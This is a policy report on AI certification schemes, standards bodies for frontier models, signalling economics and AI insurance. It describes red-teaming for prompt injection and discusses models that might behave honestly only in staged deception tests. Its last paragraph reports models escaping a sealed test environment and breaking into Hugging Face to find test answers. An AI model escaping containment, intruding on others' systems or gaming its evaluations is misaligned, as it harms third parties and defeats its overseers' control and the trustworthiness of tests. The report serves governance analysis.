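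AIUC helps an applicant for AIUC-1 fix the gaps between its current practice and the standard. AIUC then attacks the applicant's agent to see whether it misbehaves, a method known as red-teaming. According to Schellman, an audit firm that assesses companies against AIUC-1, the tests cover invented answers, leaked data, unsafe use of software tools, harmful outputs and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. Schellman then audits the evidence and decides whether the applicant meets the standard. BSI, the British standards and certification company, offers a similar combination of red-teaming and audit in its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

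AIUC-1 certification lasts a year, with new tests every quarter. One holder is Ada, which sells customer-service agents. Ada appears in a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit. The Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada* describes AIUC-1 as verifying a specific AI system or product. The Alliance lets companies already in the registry display an AIUC-1 trustmark there, so prospective customers can look them up.

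Repeated testing suits a product that changes every few weeks. If Ada's engineers changed an agent the day after a test, the next scheduled test might be about three months away, whereas UL Solutions' surveillance audits can be up to a year apart.

Even frequent tests leave considerable uncertainty. Suppose testers choose 300 attacks at random from a large collection and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the testers can be fairly confident that the rate is below roughly 1%. An agent that faces 10,000 such attacks in a year might still fail up to 100 times. Real attackers also look for a method that works and reuse it, rather than choosing attacks at random.

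### Speed, agreement and independence

| | UL 3115 | AIUC-1 | Balloted ANSI/UL standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | UL Solutions | AIUC, with advice from a consortium | A technical committee |
| When it changes | When UL Solutions decides | Every quarter | After ballots, comments and any appeals |
| Main evidence | Documents, with some demonstrations and customer-run tests | Adversarial tests and an audit | Whatever the standard requires |
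| Who decides on the certificate | UL Solutions | An auditor such as Schellman | A certifier, which need not belong to the UL family |

AIUC and UL Solutions can both respond to a new danger much faster than a standards committee can. If researchers discover a new form of prompt injection in January, AIUC can add a test for it in the next quarterly update, and UL Solutions can amend its outline as soon as its engineers write the change. A committee would have to ballot the new clause and answer objections, and attackers might have switched to another method by then.

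The same freedom makes it easier to weaken a requirement. If several large customers complain that a test is expensive, a certifier that owns its criteria can drop the test without a committee vote. Outside researchers could protest publicly, but they could not file the kind of appeal that ULSE's procedures allow. The certifier's main reason to keep the test is that buyers might otherwise stop trusting its mark.

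AIUC appears to have consulted more widely than UL Solutions, although the known members of its consortium are mostly companies that buy or sell business software. These companies have good reason to worry about an agent that leaks their customers' data, but less reason to pay for safeguards that protect strangers, such as people a criminal might defraud with a hijacked agent. A balanced committee would at least reserve some seats for other interests, even if they were hard to fill.

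AIUC-1 is probably easier to test against than UL 3115, since an attack on an agent either extracts the customer's data or doesn't, and another laboratory could repeat the attack to check the result. Some of UL 3115's topics, such as transparency and fairness, depend more on an assessor's judgement. But a week of red-teaming an agent may never reveal that nobody at the company is responsible for switching it off, which is quite easy to find by reviewing the company's documents.

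UL Solutions writes the criteria, assesses the product and issues the certificate. It also offers what it calls remediation support during the evaluation, and sells advisory services. In a website notice on medical devices, UL Solutions states that it cannot provide consultancy to customers of several of its certification programmes, but its service terms for AI certification contain no such bar. Assessors may find it awkward to fail a product that they or their colleagues have spent months advising on.

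AIUC-1 separates these jobs more clearly, because Schellman says it only assesses applicants independently and does not advise them. But AIUC still writes the standard, helps applicants meet it and runs the tests whose results the auditor examines. An auditor can reject a poor test report, but it will find it harder to notice that AIUC never tried a particular attack. Mindgard also reports that AIUC's founders include people from Anthropic, a frontier developer, and that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann invested in AIUC. These ties wouldn't matter much when assessing a shop's refund agent, but they would create a conflict of interest if AIUC had to judge an Anthropic product.

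### Training and internal use

Frontier developers can do dangerous things with a model before they have a product to certify. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in February, and its engineers use it to write code and run experiments inside the company for four months. In June, an outside firm builds a customer-service agent on the model. The agent could earn a UL 3115 or AIUC-1 certificate in July, but neither certifier would have examined the decision to train the model, the security of the computers that held it, or the work it did inside the company.

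This gap follows from what the schemes certify. UL Solutions needs a defined product with an intended use to decide which risks are relevant. For a refund chatbot, these might be bias, privacy and fraud. A general-purpose model can help with refunds, chemistry and computer intrusion, and its developer may not know all its uses when training ends. The Cloud Security Alliance says AIUC-1 is most relevant to organisations that already deploy agents at scale. Its tests assess how an agent performs in use, so they come too late to affect the decision to train the underlying model.

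The focus on deployment appears to be deliberate. Slone (2026) discussed the assurance of AI in real-world products, services and operations on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. The programme's introduction describes organisations that deploy AI as a neglected part of AI governance. They are a sensible market for a certifier, because most companies that use AI will never train a frontier model.

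UL Solutions could extend its work to earlier stages of AI development. The company said in its launch announcement that the requirements in UL 3115 would also serve as a basis for services covering AI processes and systems. But to cover training, it would need criteria for matters such as when to stop a training run, who may use an unreleased model and what evidence should be required before wider access. It would also need a developer willing to give assessors access before the model was finished.

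Product certificates might still put indirect pressure on a frontier developer. If the developer replaces the model inside a certified chatbot, the chatbot company may have to report the change and pay for reassessment. The company could ask the developer to keep the old model available for a few more months. If enough customers asked, the developer might support old versions for longer, but it could still train the new model, use it internally and release it to everyone else. A separate consensus project, INCITS 594, addresses the risks specific to frontier models. In June, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) opened the project to participants.

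## The standards being drafted for frontier AI developers

A frontier developer can already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard that covers how it runs its work. Two newer projects focus on the most capable models. INCITS, an American standards developer, is writing a framework for managing the risks of these models, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning their own standards body. Neither project appears to have published a draft by early December 2026.

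### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC published standard 42001 in December 2023. A certified company must assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems, according to Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). Bologa names AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certificate holders. AWS, Google and Microsoft hold certificates for parts of their AI operations. A customer therefore has to read each certificate's scope to learn whether it covers the team that trains the largest models or only, say, a cloud service that rents out finished ones.

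In 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. In January 2026, Britain's national accreditation service accredited BSI as the first certifier under its scheme for 42001. Neither step adds requirements for the certified companies.

A company can meet all of these requirements and still release a dangerous model. Suppose it finds in testing that a new model gives useful help to someone trying to make a pathogen more contagious. As its procedure requires, the company refers the finding to a risk committee, which decides that the model's safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable and approves the launch. When the auditor visits, the company produces a dated assessment, signed minutes and a monitoring plan. It keeps its certificate because it followed its process, whether or not the committee made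 a good decision.

A certification audit could still catch a company that breaks its own rules. If an executive skipped the committee's review to meet a 1 March launch date, the auditor could record the lapse and demand a correction. An executive who expected this might let the review go ahead. But the auditor would probably learn of the lapse months after the release, and the company could rewrite its procedure to let executives waive the review in urgent cases.

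In July 2026, Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, published a standard on similar topics for companies subject to the EU's AI Act. It covers how providers of high-risk AI systems organise and document their quality controls. The Act classifies systems as high-risk mostly by their use, such as screening job applicants, rather than by the underlying model's capability, so this standard isn't aimed at frontier development either.

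### INCITS 594

The INCITS project is titled *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*. In its June notice, ANSI said the project concerns the most advanced general-purpose systems, whose growing abilities might contribute to cyber or biological threats. The framework is meant to address the full cycle of risk management. If the committee takes that to include training and internal use, the standard would cover decisions that UL 3115 and AIUC-1 do not.

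ANSI invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to take part. The most prominent supporter is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, endorsed the project in ANSI's notice and was due to moderate a session on it in Denver on 29 July, with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley.

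The committee will have plenty of material to start from. Developers have published their own safety frameworks since late 2023, when Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI a first version of its Preparedness Framework, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), by researchers from Oxford, the Standards Council of Canada and other organisations, compares such frameworks with international risk-management standards to find where they agree, conflict or could strengthen each other. The Forum has also contributed its members' views to government work, for example in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), about a planned standard on testing and evaluating AI.

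In June, INCITS was still recruiting participants. ANSI gave no publication date, and the project's number, 594-202x, leaves the final digit of the year open. There seems to have been no public update since. The IETF drafts that Simcoe studied took an average of 774 days to become standards. At that pace, INCITS would finish in late July 2028 if it had already had a draft on the day of the June announcement. Internet protocols are a loose comparison, and INCITS could go faster if the companies want the standard badly enough.

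The signatories of the White House accord are due to have internal standards in place by the end of January, so each will probably have written its own criteria well before INCITS finishes a shared set.

### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, wants a body that could eventually stop a model's release. He set out the plan on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He based the body's design on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under federal supervision. AI companies would likewise pay most of the new body's costs, which would be high because it would need a lot of computing power and staff with rare skills. Independent technical experts and open-source representatives would sit on its board.

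The body would choose benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, and treat any model above a certain score as "frontier-class". The threshold would apply regardless of the model's country of origin or whether its developer published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The body would encourage frontier developers to publish technical details, vet key staff, protect their computers and put enough resources into safety research. Start-ups and universities with less capable models would be exempt.

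At first, developers would share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with tests relevant to national security. Once the assessment had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass it before deployment in the United States. Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. Axios published an interview with him the same day, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), in which he argued for a more "systematic" approach to regulation.

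The voluntary stage would leave the release decision with the company. Suppose a developer plans to launch on 1 March and hands over its model on 30 January. On 20 February, the testers report that the model can help a novice break into a hospital's network. The developer can add a safeguard, postpone the launch or go ahead anyway. Because Hassabis proposed 30 days as the maximum review for this stage, the developer might also hand over the model only on 26 February, leaving the testers too little time to find anything. If passing were compulsory, the company could not release a model that hadn't passed, but a private body would need legal authority to keep that model off the American market.

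Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all wanted outside scrutiny of frontier models before public release. They also favoured bodies that would set standards, certify compliance and limit access to systems judged too dangerous.

For a while, the federal government seemed likely to take part. Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal, based on FINRA, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy recount this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

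The plan then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Li Jia (2026), in a Chinese-language article for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the heads of Meta and Nvidia. Li adds that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources cited by The Information, an American technology publication.

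### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to the AFP story *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) in The Straits Times. The three companies had begun talks before Amodei publicly called on 12 September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

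Most of the other details come from unnamed sources. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

Under the plan Li describes, the Authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and set qualifications for independent auditors. It would also specify how developers should carry out promises they have already made. This could be important because a company that has promised to "test for dangerous capabilities" can keep its word with a weekend of testing. A standard could specify which dangers the company must test for, how long testers get and what they may see.

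The most pressing need is a standard for auditor qualifications. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit its signatories or what independence requires. Two developers could therefore both keep their promise to hire an auditor but get assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which would benefit from rules that favour established audit firms, but the accord does lack these definitions. Even if the Authority launches in early 2027, the companies' December deadline for hiring auditors will have passed.

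The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, already has voluntary agreements with developers for access to models before release, according to a presentation by NIST (2026). Some members of the working group doubted that CAISI had the resources for the growing amount of testing and wanted to supplement its work with more evaluations. The group had not settled how the two organisations would divide the testing.

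Membership was unsettled too. According to Li, the Authority would not initially evaluate models from Meta or many open-source developers, although it could later if those models crossed its threshold. These developers would avoid a review that might slow them down, but a year or two later they could be subject to rules their competitors had written.

Stan reported that the planners had also not set out the Authority's enforcement powers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers can find faults but cannot change a company's behaviour by themselves. Bogen argued that there would also have to be measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and an obligation to fix what the testers find.

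The companies were considering outside leaders. JRJ (2026), another Chinese financial news site, reported that they had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June, about becoming chief executive. Li's list of possible scientific advisers includes Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, although the companies had not yet contacted everyone under discussion. An independent chief executive might resist pressure from the founding companies, but would still depend on them for money and access to their models.

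No public news of the Authority seems to have appeared since September. Five days after The Information's report, the Authority's three planned founders signed the White House accord alongside Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had opposed the federal plan. The accord may have replaced the Authority, postponed it or given it more to do.

### Why a pass mark is hard to set

A pass mark for a frontier model would need a link between a test result and the harm the model might do. Engineers can set a pass mark for a water pipe because the water company knows how high the pressure in its mains will go, and a laboratory can measure the pressure at which the pipe bursts. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in the Council on Foreign Relations article that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Tabassi was formerly NIST's chief AI adviser, and Nguyen held a similar post at the National Security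 Agency.

For example, a committee might write 200 questions about handling pathogens and decide that any model scoring above 60% needs stronger safeguards before release. A new model could answer 116 correctly (58%) and pass. If a different tester then let the same model search the scientific literature and check its own work, it might answer 134 correctly (67%). The committee would need to specify which method counts, and developers would prefer the first.

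Even with the method fixed, 200 questions leave a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, so the committee could not be sure that a model scoring 58% was below the limit. A longer test would narrow the margin, but the committee still would not know how many people could cause an outbreak with help from a model that scored 60%, or whether that number would double at 70%. Safety engineers in older industries can study past accidents, but frontier AI developers, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, have to prepare for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged.

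The tests also become less useful as models improve, because the models all score close to the maximum and the test no longer distinguishes between them. Developers can, deliberately or not, train their models to do well on questions they have seen. Hassabis therefore proposed updating the evaluations about every quarter and eventually keeping some secret from the companies. At that rate, the tests would change about 12 times during the 36 months that an ISO committee may take to reach the approval stage.

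A committee could avoid some of this delay by writing a stable procedure into the standard and letting a smaller group maintain the list of tests. The standard might require developers to run "the current tests", report the results and postpone release if a model failed. But that group would then decide how strict the standard was, much as AIUC does with AIUC-1.

The British government's AI Security Institute plans to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards. It announced the plan in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, and is not seeking to impose requirements. The institute also warned that some risks now appear during development, so a test scheduled for the month before release would come too late to catch them.

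### Watermarks and deception

Hassabis's essay proposes checking that developers watermark AI-generated images, which means hiding a signal in each image that software can detect. A certifier could test this today. A standard could require at least 99% of images to carry a watermark that survives cropping and compression. The certifier would make 1,000 images through the developer's public service, crop and compress them, and run the detector. If 2% of the service's images lacked a working watermark, the sample would contain about 20 of them. A second laboratory could repeat the test.

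A watermarking requirement is well suited to certification because the certifier directly measures what the standard demands. It is less useful against the dangers that concern INCITS. A watermark may help a newspaper identify a fake photograph, but it does not prevent a model from helping someone attack a power grid.

Hassabis also wants testers to look for signs of deception. To check a hypothetical requirement that a model "shall not deceive its operators about matters of safety", testers might stage 1,000 situations in which the model could gain something by lying, for example by concealing a mistake to finish a task. If the model tells the truth every time, it may be honest, or it may have recognised the staged situations and behaved well only in them.

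Testing more scenarios of the same kind would not show whether a model will deceive people. The earlier calculation from 300 failed attacks on an agent assumed that the testers had chosen the attacks at random. Nobody can draw a random sample of the situations in which a future model might have a reason to deceive people, and a deceptive model might behave differently in a test than in real use. Researchers may eventually learn to detect deception from a model's internal workings, but no method does this reliably yet, so a committee can't base a pass mark on one.

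The deception test is still worth running. If the model lies in 40 of the 1,000 situations, the problem is serious enough to justify withholding a certificate, and a standard could reasonably require the developer to delay release. A clean result is weak grounds for issuing a certificate, so a careful standard would have the certificate state which tests the model passed without declaring the model honest.

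### Whether developers should lead the drafting

*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) found considerable ambiguity about what to standardise for advanced AI, when to do it and who should be responsible. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would lead the drafting if they launched the Authority as reported. At INCITS, they would sit on a committee with other interested parties, under ANSI's rules on balance and objections.

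The companies know things that other drafters would struggle to find out. Their engineers have watched the models fail in training, tried safeguards that didn't work, and seen how results change when testers get better tools. Even critics accept this. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), grants that developers have deep technical expertise that should inform federal rules. A committee without that knowledge might require a test that every model passes, or one that no laboratory could carry out.

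Developers might also act faster, because three companies that already agree on the outline can write a testing protocol without recruiting a balanced committee or answering every objection. But this advantage is smaller than it looked in September, since the Authority has apparently not even announced a charter.

The best argument for letting developers lead the drafting is probably that companies are more likely to accept rules they helped write. A voluntary standard restrains only the companies that accept it. If INCITS published a strict standard in 2028 and no frontier developer applied for a certificate, the standard would not delay any releases.

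But the same companies would be setting the limit for their own products. Suppose they must agree on a danger score above which a model needs another two months of work before release. If their next models are likely to score 62, 64 and 65, a limit of 60 would delay all three and a limit of 70 would delay none. Their engineers could find respectable technical reasons for 70, especially when nobody can show that 60 is right. ARI concludes that those who might benefit from weak oversight should not write their own rules.

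Smaller rivals worry about being shut out. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, The Straits Times reported. Cohere competes with them and so has its own reasons for objecting, but compliance costs do fall more heavily on small companies. If an assessment cost $5 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 10%. Hassabis's exemption for less capable models would help most start-ups, but not one that built a frontier model cheaply.

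Hassabis expects companies to work with the body on critical faults discovered after release, which would be harder for open-weight developers. A company can quickly fix a model for every user if the model runs only on its own computers. Once it has published the weights, it can release a corrected version but can't change the copies other people have already downloaded. If the drafters require developers to be able to correct or withdraw every copy, they will rule out open weights. Such a requirement may be justified on safety grounds when a model is dangerous enough, but it would also benefit companies that sell access to closed models.

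Rules could be lenient about danger and still hard on newcomers. They might set a limit that the founders' models easily meet while requiring reports that only a large compliance department can produce. Adding more companies to the drafting group would make it harder to exclude rivals, but all the members might still prefer a lenient limit.

The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes that money from outside the AI industry pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", while the companies help pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an AI engineering organisation. Developers could then contribute their tests and knowledge without choosing the pass mark. This seems better than leaving both to the three companies, but someone would have to provide the outside money, and the developers would still have to agree to be tested.

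## Why companies seek certification and what customers ask for

A frontier developer might agree to outside testing, even if no law requires it, because its customers want proof that its products are safe. Suppose a bank is choosing between two companies that sell AI agents for answering customers' emails. Both promise to protect account details, but a careless company can make that promise as easily as a careful one. A week's trial of each agent wouldn't show the bank who at each company holds the passwords, or whether anyone there would notice an intruder.

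### When a certificate separates careful sellers from careless ones

A certificate helps the bank if careful sellers can earn one more cheaply than careless sellers can. Economists call this signalling. Michael Spence worked out the idea in the 1970s, using job applicants and their education as the example. For certification, the condition is:

C_careful < B < C_careless

B is the extra profit a seller makes in a year by holding the certificate, and C is what each kind of seller must spend to pass. The size of B depends on how much customers expect to lose by choosing badly. If each customer will pay a careful seller extra, up to the loss it expects to avoid, then:

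B = n × (p_careless − p_careful) × D

Here n is the number of customers, p is the yearly chance of a data leak with each kind of seller, and D is the cost of a leak to the customer.

In an invented example, each seller has ten customers, and a leak costs a customer $1 million. The yearly chance of a leak is 4% with the careless seller and 1% with the careful one, so B, the gain from certification before costs, is 10 × 0.03 × $1 million, or $300,000. The audit costs either seller $60,000. The careful seller already has good security and spends another $40,000 documenting it, for a total of $100,000. The careless seller would have to rebuild its systems for $440,000, for a total of $500,000. Certification would therefore gain the careful seller $200,000 and lose the careless seller $200,000, so only the careful one applies, and customers can treat a missing certificate as a sign of poor security.

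In this example, certification moves business to the careful seller, but neither seller has changed its security. If each seller had twenty customers, B would be $600,000 and the careless seller would find it worthwhile to rebuild. The certificate would then no longer distinguish the two sellers, but the careless seller's customers would be safer.

A weak audit undermines all of this. If the careless seller can satisfy the auditor with $150,000 worth of policies that nobody follows, it will pay $210,000, including the $60,000 audit fee, to earn $300,000. It may also apply without fixing anything, which is worth the fee if its chance of passing is above 20%. Customers who discover that careless companies hold the certificate will stop paying extra for it, and careful companies will have no reason to apply.

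### How fire insurers created Underwriters Laboratories

Fire insurers in the 1890s had the bank's problem on a much larger scale. The Hustle's *The tiny logos behind a global power shift* reports that repeated city fires had brought their industry close to collapse by 1893. The president of the National Board of Fire Underwriters warned colleagues, "It will require only one more disaster." Electricity was adding new hazards to insured buildings, and underwriters could hardly judge hidden wires or sockets from an office.

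That year William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, inspected electrical installations at the Chicago world's fair. He then opened a laboratory above a fire patrol station with two employees, $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional insurers' organisations, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. The first test, on 24 March 1894, was of an asbestos paper that its maker described as non-absorbent and non-combustible. The paper did not burn but absorbed water, which made it unsuitable as insulation, according to Wernick (2018), in *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*.

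The laboratory published its first list of approved electrical fittings in 1898. Its 1901 charter allowed it to make contracts with manufacturers about recommending their appliances to insurers. Insurers got test results they could trust, and manufacturers got a recommendation that could help them sell to anyone who needed fire insurance. By about 1916 manufacturers' fees covered the laboratory's costs, and the insurers stopped supporting it directly.

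In a 1914 address to fire-protection specialists, which Schulte (2012) reprints in *Fire Protection History-Part 91*, Merrill described the system, which aimed to let property owners tell superior goods from inferior ones. Manufacturers had used about 40 million of the laboratory's labels the year before, up from a few thousand when the service began nine years earlier, and inspectors were visiting about 1,000 factories. Merrill also argued that labels freed manufacturers from having to cut quality to compete. This claim fits the signalling model, but Merrill had a commercial interest in making it because he was selling the labels.

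Underwriters Laboratories could not keep dangerous products off the market. An electric iron introduced in 1912 became very popular, although early models often started fires. The laboratory held to its standard and listed no flat iron until 1926, when one with automatic temperature control passed its tests. Until then, people kept buying irons without its mark.

Fire insurers also had an unusually broad interest in safety. A faulty iron in one flat could burn down the neighbours' homes, and an insurer that covered several homes on the street would pay for the neighbours' losses too.

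### How ISO 9001 and SOC 2 spread through supply chains

Corporate buyers created demand for ISO 9001 certification, as insurers had for Merrill's labels. ISO published the quality-management standard in 1987, and large manufacturers began asking suppliers for certificates, which saved them from auditing every supplier themselves. In the 1990s the big American carmakers wrote an extended version called QS-9000, and Chrysler and General Motors gave their suppliers until 1997 to get certified.

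A certified company must evaluate its suppliers. It doesn't have to require certificates from them, but doing so is often the easiest way to satisfy its auditor. If a carmaker requires certification from its 500 direct suppliers, and each of those has ten suppliers of its own, the requirement can spread to as many as 5,000 more companies at the next level.

ISO's annual survey has counted more than a million ISO 9001 certificates worldwide in some years. Certifiers report their numbers voluntarily, so the total can fall sharply when those in a large country don't take part. The survey doesn't record how many companies sought certification because a customer insisted.

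Software companies went through something similar with SOC 2, a set of security criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An accounting firm examines how a service provider protects its customers' data and writes a report listing any failures it found. This is technically an audit report, not a certificate. A Type 1 report covers the design of the provider's controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report covers how well they worked over a period of months.

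A bank can ask each software supplier for a SOC 2 report instead of sending it a 200-question form. The supplier must show its auditor that it manages the risks from its own vendors, so it asks them for reports in turn. These reports are usually confidential and nobody keeps a public register of them, so there is no reliable count.

ISO 9001 and SOC 2 did not need a law to spread. But the customers who ask for them are trying to avoid their own losses. A carmaker asks for ISO 9001 because it wants parts that fit, and a bank asks for SOC 2 because it wants its data kept private.

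### What buyers want from AI vendors

UL Solutions reports strong demand for its UL 3115 certificate. Its chief executive, Jennifer Scanlon, told Fortune that customers were "clamoring to have at least a standard that they can adhere to" (Brady, 2026, *UL Solutions rolls out a new standard to fill a gap*). These customers are companies that make AI products and want to reassure their own customers. UL Solutions tells them that certification can help with market access and set their brands apart. Slone described the company's role as providing "credible trust signals".

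Scanlon runs the company that sells the certificate, so outside evidence would be more persuasive. Brady counted two certified products in March 2026, more than four months after the launch. Assessments take time and the service was new, so the low number doesn't prove that demand was weak. But with so few certified products, buyers were not yet routinely turning away uncertified ones.

The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, counted 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which includes testing, auditing and advice as well as certification. These companies added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, and the department thinks the figure could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removes barriers to using AI. But independent assessors make up a relatively small part of this market, so the totals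 are a poor measure of demand for certificates. There seems to be no public count of how many large companies refuse to buy an AI product without a certificate.

### Insurers and AI exclusions

Insurers could create that demand, as they did in the 1890s, but so far many are preparing to exclude AI risks from their policies. The most detailed account is *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. The report recommends licensing private verifiers for AI. Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored the work, promotes the same policy.

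Many current business policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so they may cover AI losses that nobody priced. More than 60 American insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI risks. State regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April, according to reporting by The Information that CSIS cites. Most of the filings use three standard forms from Verisk, a company that supplies policy wording to insurers:

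| Form | What an insurer can exclude if generative AI is involved |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* explains that these forms define generative AI as any trained system that can create content or responses, including text and code, which would include a refund chatbot. The insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed an even broader exclusion for any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff might put the defendant's coverage at risk just by mentioning AI in a complaint.

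An insurer that files an AI exclusion doesn't have to use it. AIG filed one and then said it had no current plans to use it. In July nobody knew how many insurers were adopting the Verisk forms, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told the magazine that some insurers might hesitate because strict exclusions make a policy harder to sell. By November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and most clients hadn't checked their cover, according to Lucas's *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (2026). John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to Saini's *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty,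 Marsh CEO Says* (2026).

If an insurer excludes all AI-related losses, a business has no insurance reason to prefer a certified AI product, because the insurer won't pay either way. The exclusion may still make the business more careful. A retailer that has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes itself might ask the vendor for better evidence than it did when an insurer covered them.

A few insurers directly reward companies for evidence about their AI. AIUC requires certification to AIUC-1 for its cover, which goes up to $50 million per customer. ElevenLabs, an AI voice company, became a policyholder in February 2026. Munich Re agrees an error rate with the customer and pays if the AI exceeds it. Beazley's underwriters ask set questions about how an applicant governs its AI. An insurer that pays for faults its assessors miss has a stronger reason to look for them than a certifier whose liability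 is limited to its fee.

Businesses say they would buy more insurance against AI threats. In 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, surveyed 600 corporate insurance decision-makers in six countries. More than 90% said they needed cover for AI threats, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% extra for it. They may not buy what they said they would, and they were asking for insurance, not certificates. Insurers find it hard to offer this cover because they can't see how clients use AI. In a mid-2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's insurance market, respondents mostly relied on opinion because they lacked data. Certification could supply some of the missing information about a company's safeguards, though insurers would need years of claims to learn how much those safeguards reduce losses.

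The shortage of insurance cover may be temporary. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, insurance-law scholars whom CSIS cites, argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They expect a specialist market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. The cyberattack market took about twenty years to mature.

### Harm to people outside the sale

The formula for B includes only the customer's loss. Suppose a developer's weak safeguards also add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance that a criminal uses its model to do $5 billion of damage to strangers. The expected harm is $5 million a year, more than sixteen times the extra $300,000 that the ten customers would pay for a careful seller. If the standard required a $400,000 safeguard that removed this risk, the careful seller's cost of certification would rise from $100,000 to $500,000. Customers would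 still pay only $300,000 extra, so neither seller would apply.

Put generally, the argument runs as follows:

1. Buyers pay for a certificate according to the losses they expect it to spare them.
2. Many of the worst harms from frontier models would fall on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer.
3. Buyers would bear little of the cost of those harms afterwards.
4. Buyers will therefore pay little for a certificate that requires safeguards against them.

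Governments are the main exception to the claim that buyers pay only to protect themselves. A government helps pay for the damage when an attack shuts down a city's hospitals, and voters may punish it for failing to prevent the attack. It could refuse to buy from developers that lack safeguards against such attacks. But the official who buys a model for a tax office has a budget and a deadline, and is likely to care most about accurate tax calculations unless procurement rules also require those safeguards.

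An incident in July 2026 illustrates how an AI developer can harm a company that isn't its customer. OpenAI was testing models' hacking ability in a sealed environment, with their safety guardrails switched off. The models found a flaw in the barrier, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in search of the test answers. CSIS notes that Hugging Face had little leverage because it had no contract with OpenAI. Hugging Face asked for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed to this when CSIS was writing. A bank choosing an email agent from OpenAI would have had little reason to ask how OpenAI isolated its test machines.

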